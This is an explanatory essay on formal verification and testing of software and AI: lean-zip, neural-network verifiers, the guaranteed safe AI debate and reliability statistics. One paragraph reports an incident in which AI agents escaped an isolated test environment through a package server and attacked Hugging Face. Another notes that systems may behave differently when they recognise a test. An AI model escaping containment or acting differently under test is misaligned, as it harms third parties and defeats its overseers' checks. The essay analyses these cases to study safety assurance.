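In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura announced that Claude, with little human guidance, had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, ran the project, called lean-zip. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes), at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

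The size limit has no practical purpose. According to de Moura, the AI chose it because it was enough to finish the proof. The theorem would also hold for a library whose compression and decompression both left the data unchanged, so it doesn't show that lean-zip produces proper zlib files. The evidence for that includes zlib's existing tests, which the Lean version passed.

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who writes the blog kirancodes, tested lean-zip by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Gopinathan used a Claude agent and deleted the theorems and documentation so that it would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 hostile files by hand. It found no memory errors in the application code, although zlib has had such errors for decades. Because these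 tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors, the test adds little to the theorem's guarantee of correct output.

The agent found two bugs outside the proofs. The first was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which no theorem covered. The reader took the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and requested that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program.

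The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is the largest 64-bit number, the sum overflows, as when 300 mg turned into 44 mg in the 8-bit example, and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program may then write far beyond the reserved space, which attackers can sometimes exploit. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

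Gopinathan titled the post "Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug". On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called ctmnt objected that Gopinathan had found no errors in the proved code, and others said the title suggested a flaw in the proof. Gopinathan replied that a bug anywhere in the binary counts, since someone who loses money to a buffer overflow won't care whether it was in the runtime.

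The critics are right that neither bug contradicts the theorem. But Gopinathan was answering a strong claim by de Moura, who two weeks earlier, in a talk about the same library, had described the code as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem has a size limit, and the archive reader had no theorem. It would have been fairer to both sides to say that Lean proved the compression code correct and that the program around it had bugs. John Regehr, who worked on Csmith, praised the post and compared it to his own experience with CompCert (regehr, 2026, on social media).

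### Two classic objections

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that verification could not make people as confident in programs as they are in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to one another and using the result. They thought nobody would do this with proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They also argued that specifications of real programs would be long and complicated, that people could only judge informally whether a specification described what they wanted, and that programs change too often for anyone to keep their proofs up to date.

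The record is mostly against the claim by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that a proof needs human readers to be trusted. Few people can have read all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, but a proof checker has checked every step. Outsiders tried hard to break the verified parts of CompCert, the three distributed systems and lean-zip, and found no bugs in those parts. However, these are only a few projects, all run by experts, and a failed search can't show that there are no bugs. Lipton's own blog quoted the CompCert result, including the praise for the compiler's "apparent unbreakability", in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

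Klein and colleagues' point about specifications has held up better. They concede that a cynic might say their proof shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the C code, uses simpler concepts and rules out whole classes of bugs. This makes it easier for people to judge whether the specification is right, but they still have to judge it, and two of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in specifications.

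The seL4 project also shows that changes to verified software can take more work to prove than to write. One small new feature took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. A set of larger features took several months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof is about an abstract object, whereas a running program is a physical process, and that only observation can show that a particular machine behaves as the proof assumes. This is correct, and Lean's runtime bug is an example. The same limit applies even more strongly to proofs about a program's physical surroundings.

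The proof is still useful, because its conclusion holds if its assumptions do, and a tester who knows the assumptions knows where to look for bugs. In the distributed systems, the bugs were in connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for those parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Researchers can also prove some of the assumptions, as the seL4 team did when it extended its proof to the binary code.

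### What AI has done to the cost

For decades, the strongest practical objection to formal verification was the amount of work it took. The proof for the seL4 kernel took about nine times as much work as the kernel itself. In July 2026, ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* described a project in which verification took much less work. Adam Langley, who writes the blog, wrote a decompressor in Lean for the Zstandard compression format. The decompressor decodes data with a table of states, and fast decoding relies on subtle properties of this table. One is that for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that next state.

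Several language models could prove this and three related properties in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription's quota. They had to rewrite some of the code to make the proof easier. Langley's decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one, and an attempt to prove hand-optimised assembly code equivalent to Lean functions worked only for tiny functions. Langley also warns that proof effort may grow disproportionately in larger systems.

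Benchmark results have changed just as fast. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a system around Anthropic's Fable 5 model that runs many agents, which try different routes to a proof. It proved or disproved all 189 statements in VERINA, a set of verification tasks on which the best single-attempt score in 2025 was 4.9%. Of 600 proof obligations from industrial software, it proved 588 and disproved nine. Earlier models had proved at most 3%.

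The same system did less well on code closer to what programmers write. Ganguly and colleagues had a model solve programming-contest problems in Rust, translated the solutions into Lean and generated statements about them. Proofs of these statements must deal with overflow, list positions that don't exist and values that change inside loops. With 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements. It proved 31.0% of statements that fully describe what a function requires and returns, like the one for `MaxDose`.

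Large existing proofs have their own conventions, which general models can get wrong. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models recognised a theorem from seL4 but misused the special tactic that seL4's proofs rely on. That study appeared in March, and newer models may do better.

Projects that would once have needed a large team are now under way. Liang (2026) counts about 660 Claude sessions for lean-zip over two months in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, is working with the messaging service Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's encryption protocol and its Rust code. The company Galois is using AI to verify older VPN software. Ilya Sergey, who studies verified distributed systems, wrote in August that individual researchers could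 now do in weeks what used to take months, and in October announced a company that aims to prove "all the world's software correct and secure".

Making proofs easier to produce also weakens the objection that programs keep changing, because a model can try to repair the proof after each change. It doesn't prevent bugs in parts of the software that nobody thought to verify, such as an archive reader.

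### Proofs of too little

When a model writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, the verifier may have little to check. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Dafny code for short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. If you deleted both `ensures` lines from `MaxDose`, Dafny would still check that the loop ends and never reads past the end of the list, but the function could return any number. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification.

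The earlier system's prompt did not ask for postconditions, so these figures don't measure how well the model can write them. But they show that the share of programs a verifier accepts can be almost meaningless.

In Vempaty and colleagues' system, one agent writes a specification, and every proof must refer to it. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on an easier problem set and 14.8% on a harder set failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools are right, the likely cause is a specification that doesn't match the problem. In their example, the specification for a maximum requires only that the result not be negative, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. On the harder set, only 7.8% of 6,870 attempts succeeded from end to end.

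De Moura expects specification to become the main work of software engineers, and suggests a shortcut in which a person writes a slow program simple enough to be obviously correct, and an AI writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. This works well for finding the largest dose, where the slow program could compare every dose with every other. For a ZIP reader, the person would still have to decide what the slow program should do with a 156-byte file whose declared size is in exabytes.

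## Proofs about neural networks and the physical world

A neural network is also a program. It multiplies, adds and applies a few other simple operations in a fixed order. But training software sets the network's weights, which are the numbers it multiplies by, and nobody writes down why they have those values. So no programmer can supply invariants for the network, as one can for `MaxDose`. A verifier can still prove a statement about the finished network's output for every input in a given range.

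### One unit, bounded three ways

Suppose a very small network receives the gap to the car in front, $x$ metres, and returns the braking force as a percentage of the maximum:

$$y = 100 - x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100)$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. At a gap of 30 m, the ReLU gives 0 and the car brakes at 70%. Beyond 100 m, the ReLU cancels the rest of the formula and the car doesn't brake. The aim is to prove that $y$ stays between 0 and 100 for every gap from 0 to 200 m.

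Interval arithmetic quickly bounds $y$ between −100 and 200, because the term $100 - x$ lies between −100 and 100 and the ReLU lies between 0 and 100. This bound is correct but useless, because it allows both terms to reach their maximum at once, although they depend on the same $x$.

Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact range. Up to 100 m, the ReLU is 0 and $y = 100 - x$, which lies between 0 and 100. From 100 m on, the ReLU is $x - 100$ and $y$ is 0. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units can require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

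A compromise is to enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. For gaps from 0 to 200 m, the ReLU is never below $x - 100$ and never above $x/2$. Substituting these lines into the formula shows that $y$ is at least 0 and at most $100 - x/2$, which never exceeds 100. This is enough to answer the question here without splitting into cases. In larger networks the enclosures are often too loose, so the best current verifiers start with lines and split a unit into cases only where necessary.

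### Advice for avoiding a collision

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, raised this to 300. They tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that fit into 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

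To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs like the laboratory's timetable problem. It first ignores the link between each ReLU's input and output, then repairs the links one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often it needed to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

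For 42 networks, Reluplex proved that in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, the network never outputs advice that no turn is needed. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the search ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found an input on which one network's output was inconsistent with the original table, a fault that retraining was meant to fix. A further property failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but people decided the behaviour was acceptable, so the specification was wrong.

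Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic and did not rule out false proofs caused by rounding. The properties also concern only the networks' advice. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move, which the networks don't describe.

### The verifiers of 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

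The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Some of its results were:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone settles into stable flight | 80 of 80 |
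| Power-grid predictor | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings nearly respect the grid's limits | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 160 of 200 |

The shares depend on how the organisers and their contributors chose the problems. The image set, for example, leaves out images that a basic method can handle. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. No problem concerned a whole large language model. In the closest set, a language model had turned sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and the tools verified a network of about 4,000 parameters that classified the lists.

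Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. One classifier of small photographs labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of them, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct if no pixel changes by more than 2/255 of the brightness range. For a similar network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

The verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. The tools provide no certificate when they report that no counterexample exists, though the organisers hope to require one eventually. Claude Code wrote most of the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems and was not among the eight tools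 with faulty answers.

### Why "recognizes a pedestrian" has no such proof

A theorem that a network recognizes pedestrians would need a formal definition, in terms of pixel values, of every image that shows a person, including a person in a wheelchair, under an umbrella or half hidden by a van. Two lines of Dafny are enough to define the largest dose in a list, but nobody can write such a definition for pedestrians, which is why engineers train networks for this task. They have a finite set of labelled photographs instead, and testing the network on those gives an error rate.

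Robustness, the property in the last row of the table, is a partial substitute. It covers all images that differ only slightly from one photograph. If the network mistakes the person in that photograph for a lamp post, a verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake on all those images. A photograph taken a second later will usually fall outside this range, because the person has moved and many pixels have changed a lot.

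Another set of problems in the competition comes closer to real scenes by joining two networks. The first generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the second estimates the distance from the image. A verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance over a range of settings. The winner settled 20 of these 21 problems, eight with proofs and 12 with counterexamples. The proofs cover only images that the first network can generate, which may differ from what a real camera records.

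Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole vehicle even when they can't define correct recognition. For example, "the car never hits a person" describes physical positions, so it can be stated without specifying which pixels show a person. But proving it requires a mathematical model of the car, the road and the people on it.

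### A valid proof on a wet road

Suppose a car brakes fully as soon as an obstacle is 40 m ahead. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes act and a friction coefficient $\mu$ between tyres and road, it stops after

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Assume a delay of 0.2 seconds and a friction coefficient of at least 0.7, which is plausible for dry asphalt. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs at most 4 + 29.1 = 33.1 m. Because lower speeds and higher friction only shorten the distance, this proves that the car stops in time at every speed up to 72 km/h. Lean could check the proof.

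On a wet road the friction coefficient might be 0.4. The car then needs 55 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 39 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it covers only roads with a coefficient of at least 0.7.

An engineer could extend the theorem to icy roads with a friction coefficient of 0.1, but the car would have to stay below about 31 km/h on every road, or start braking more than 200 m away. A car that measured the friction could go faster on dry roads, but the proof would then depend on how accurate the measurement was.

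The drone proofs in the table have a similar limit. The verifier proves only that the controller keeps a model of the drone stable. The model is a small neural network trained to imitate how the drone moves.

### The logical form of a safety claim

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain what kind of statement a safety claim is. Let $\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$ mean that program $P$, run on input $x$ for $s$ steps, has done something forbidden. A computer can check this for any particular $x$ and $s$ by running the program. $P$ is safe if

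$$\forall x\, \forall s\, \neg\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$$

In words, no input leads to a violation after any number of steps. Logicians call such a statement Π₁ ("pi-one"). The opposite claim, that some input does lead to a violation, is Σ₁ ("sigma-one"), and a single example proves it. The claim that a theorem has a proof is also Σ₁, so a language model that fails ninety-nine times can still succeed by finding one valid proof. Similarly, a defender has to rule out every attack because an attacker needs only one to work.

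Alan Turing's work from 1936 implies that no program can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Kang and Kim prove that a language model can't remove this limit by suggesting which attacks to try. However good its suggestions are, a search that always stops will miss infinitely many unsafe programs. People can still prove particular programs safe, usually with an invariant. Networks like those in ACAS Xu are an easier case because they always finish after the same number of steps. Given enough time, a verifier could in principle settle every property of the kind Katz and colleagues tested.

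People who rely on a safety proof still have to trust the checker, the consistency of the logic and the definitions, as they do with any theorem in Lean. Kang and Kim also assume that the deployed system can do nothing that its model cannot do, an assumption that pure mathematics doesn't need.

Their example is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents in an isolated environment whose only connection to the internet was a server that supplied software packages. The agents escaped through that server, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment on the assumption that the server only fetched packages, but the agents could also make it send other requests. Kang and Kim note that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have stopped the agents from escaping. This case differs from the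 wet road because an attacker looks for the assumption that fails.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper by 17 researchers including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that developers should give powerful AI systems safety guarantees of this kind. It argues that tests can't justify enough confidence, because testers may overlook a serious failure and a system may behave differently once it recognises a test. A guaranteed safe system would need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper ranks possible versions of each by how much safety they would provide.

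| Component | In the braking example | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The formula for $d$ and the range of friction | 0: assumptions hidden in the training data | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | The car stops before the obstacle | 0: none | 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | The proof that $d$ is below 40 m | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

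On the verifier scale, a standard set of tests is at level 2 and basic fuzzing is at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't covered yet. Level 9 requires an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold within the world model, and a formal proof qualifies even if nobody can read it.

The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each plan before the system carries it out. The world model can include everything people might do, for example that a pedestrian may run in any direction at up to 3 m/s, instead of predicting exactly what they will do. The verifier then has to check the plan against every possibility, so the car has to drive more cautiously when the range is wider.

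Dalrymple and colleagues also show how an unreliable world model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For example, if the friction assumption fails at one stop in 100,000, the proof guarantees only about a 90% chance that the car will stop in time at all of its next 10,000 stops. Somebody has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from measurements of real roads because it can't be derived from the proof, so this guarantee too depends on statistics.

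### Dickson's objections

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson criticised the proposal, together with an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The argument has five steps:

1. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers verified that certain bugs could not make its software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.
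2. The most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus is harmful, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.
3. Even a perfect model needs data about its starting point. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the result took up 1.4 petabytes.
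4. AI will help with proofs much sooner than with models and measurements. Systems at the level of human experts may not be enough, since human experts have worked on these problems for decades. Superintelligent systems might be, but by then it would be too late.
5. A buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine on the table. That would take continual physical inspections, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect anything.

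Dickson expects formal methods to go on making software and vehicles safer, but not to provide proofs that a drone will never hurt anyone.

### The replies

One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating a human body. But they also discuss agents that diagnose diseases and robots that must never harm anyone in the home. Dickson's second and third steps are stronger objections to these broader goals.

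Omohundro, who co-wrote both papers, answered with the example of bridges. Engineers design them with rules whose limits they know, and the bridges stand for decades. Engineers could write these rules in Lean, and an AI system that designed a bridge could supply a proof that the design followed them. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. Another participant replied that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that this is why people need proofs that cover every attack of a specified kind.

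The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and struck it. In a discussion of the collapse, a commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The task is impossible at the level of basic physics and trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro conceded that proofs can't prevent physical failures in general. They can limit the probability of failure and the damage if the model includes the right threats. Omohundro's nearer-term aims are software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets.

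Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex. They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to critics who prefer testing, since a test result also carries over only if the world stays similar. They argue less convincingly that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, people can build a sufficiently accurate model. By Kang and Kim's distinction, the plan needs only one course of events to work, whereas the safety proof has to cover them all.

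In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out the threats directly. The two kinds of work overlap, since a list of threats is also the starting point for a specification.

### Changes to the British programme

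Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its proposals first.

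In late 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI progress would probably soon supply many of the same capabilities. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, says in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the money went to tools for modelling and proof instead. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme has turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

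Ammann's document from May 2026 sets out goals for a programme that ends in late 2027. The programme aims to build a common mathematical language for software, physical processes and neural networks, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a proof. It also aims to have an AI system search for a certificate that a controller is safe, which a small program would check. For a drone, the certificate could be a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling until the drone is stable.

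The change of plan supports part of Dickson's fourth step. AI progressed faster than the programme's founders had expected, and the first applications are now in software, where a model can match the real system far more closely than it can a human body. Power grids and other physical systems remain in the programme. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. For the braking car, these include the 0.2-second delay and the friction coefficient of 0.7.

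## Required failure rates, the limits of testing and industry rules

Where a proof is missing or rests on measured assumptions, people have to rely on tests. How many tests in a row must a system pass to show that its failures are rare enough?

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. It gets through all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the $p$ at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

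$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. If 300 trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 failure-free trials, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The rule is less accurate for very short tests. For the nine dosing questions, it gives a limit of 33% instead of 28%. A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

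As with any error rate, the limit applies only to conditions similar to those of the trials.

### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

Regulators of large passenger aircraft limit how often each kind of failure may happen, according to the harm it could do. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. The rule of three gives how long one unit would have to run without a failure to support each limit. The last column gives the corresponding grade in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software.

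| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free running on one unit | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 340,000 years | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 4 months | D |

The limit for catastrophes is less strict than it may look when applied to a whole fleet. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems. These figures imply that each aircraft flies about nine hours a day. At that rate, the fleet would need 900 years to log three billion hours.

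In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a failure rate ten times lower than the limit in the table. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, but they can rarely afford more than ten copies because the equipment is so expensive.

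Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate doesn't avoid the need for impractically long tests, because the rarest bugs take so long to appear. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage of debugging and on 0.08% five bugs later. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about three in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and the last one would take over 300,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

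### Several versions of one program

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Each version's own failure rate is still high enough to measure by testing.

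The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never influence each other, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Voting among language-model answers has the same problem.

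Testers also cannot confirm that very reliable versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If two actually fail together once in ten million hours, joint failures are several hundred times more frequent than that, but a century of testing would have a more than 90% chance of showing none. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence but never establish it at these levels of reliability.

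They found one exception, a system that receives only one input a month, which could reach the strict limit after an expected 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. This doesn't help with flight controls, but it matters for emergency systems that are rarely needed. Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can simulate far more tests. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) warn that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are right.

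### How much a clean record should change someone's mind

The rule of three does not use anything an engineer already knows about a system. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper therefore also asks what a person should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of a further $t$ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

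After 1,000 hours without a failure, this person would give the system an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. For even odds of a billion hours, they would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. Someone who will test for only 1,000 hours but wants to end up confident of a million must already be nearly that confident at the start, based on other evidence.

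A developer's record is one candidate. If a company has built ten similar systems and all of them met the target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing it. Few developers have even ten comparable successes that anyone has confirmed.

Proof is another source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof might contain mistakes or describe the world wrongly. They expected better tools to reduce the first problem, and proof checkers have done so. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none where proofs already did.

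A small remaining doubt can outweigh a very low claimed failure rate. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. In the worst case, the system fails every time if the engineer is wrong. With a doubt of $x$ and a claimed limit of $y$, the probability of failure is then at most

$$x+(1-x)y$$

which here is about 1%, a hundred times the claimed limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study cautious claims of this kind. Few real systems would fail every time, but a number such as one in a billion means little unless the people who state it also say how sure they are.

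### A tested system with a proved backup

Designers can avoid relying so heavily on any one program. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that did not allow anyone to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claim at that limit. A plant that needs a lower failure rate has to add a separate safety system.

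Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby later found a way to combine testing with proof in such a design. Suppose a shutdown system has two channels, and either can stop the reactor. Channel A is complex, and testers have measured how often it fails. Channel B is simple enough to prove correct. The reactor is in danger only if both fail, and B can fail only if it has a flaw. Whether B has a flaw is settled before any emergency occurs, so it doesn't depend on whether this emergency is a hard one for A. Therefore

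$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B has a flaw})$$

If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that B has a flaw, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. This calculation avoids the assumption that undermined the three-version design, because it multiplies A's failure rate by the probability that B has a flaw, not by B's failure rate.

The 1% is invented, and a realistic figure is hard to find. It would have to account for a wrong specification, a bad sensor and faulty code around the proved program, which is where testers found the bugs in verified systems. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Studies of CompCert and of the three distributed systems have since provided some data, but on too few programs to estimate a probability.

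Engineers still disagree about whether to use probabilities for software. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected colleagues who think that such numbers encourage self-delusion when failures come from design mistakes. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that the failure rate can be quantified in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all. Ashmore concludes that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This middle position seems right, since ignoring a measurable failure rate is wasteful and quoting a rate of one in a billion that nobody could have measured is misleading.

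### Breast cancer screening with AI

Mammography doesn't require such extreme figures. Radiologists miss many cancers, so a trial of practical size can show whether AI helps. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas.

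| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would miss more cancers that were then found before the next screening. The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so AI passed, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces such cancers. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to earlier results from the trial summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

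The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit of AI. The figures imply that screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. However, the improvement was in detecting invasive cancers and not the earliest, non-invasive kind, which makes it less likely that the extra cancers were mostly harmless.

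The result is good evidence for using the system in a similar screening programme, even though nobody proved anything about the network and the group with AI still missed about a fifth of the cancers. It applies to AI and radiologists working together, and doesn't show how well the AI would do alone.

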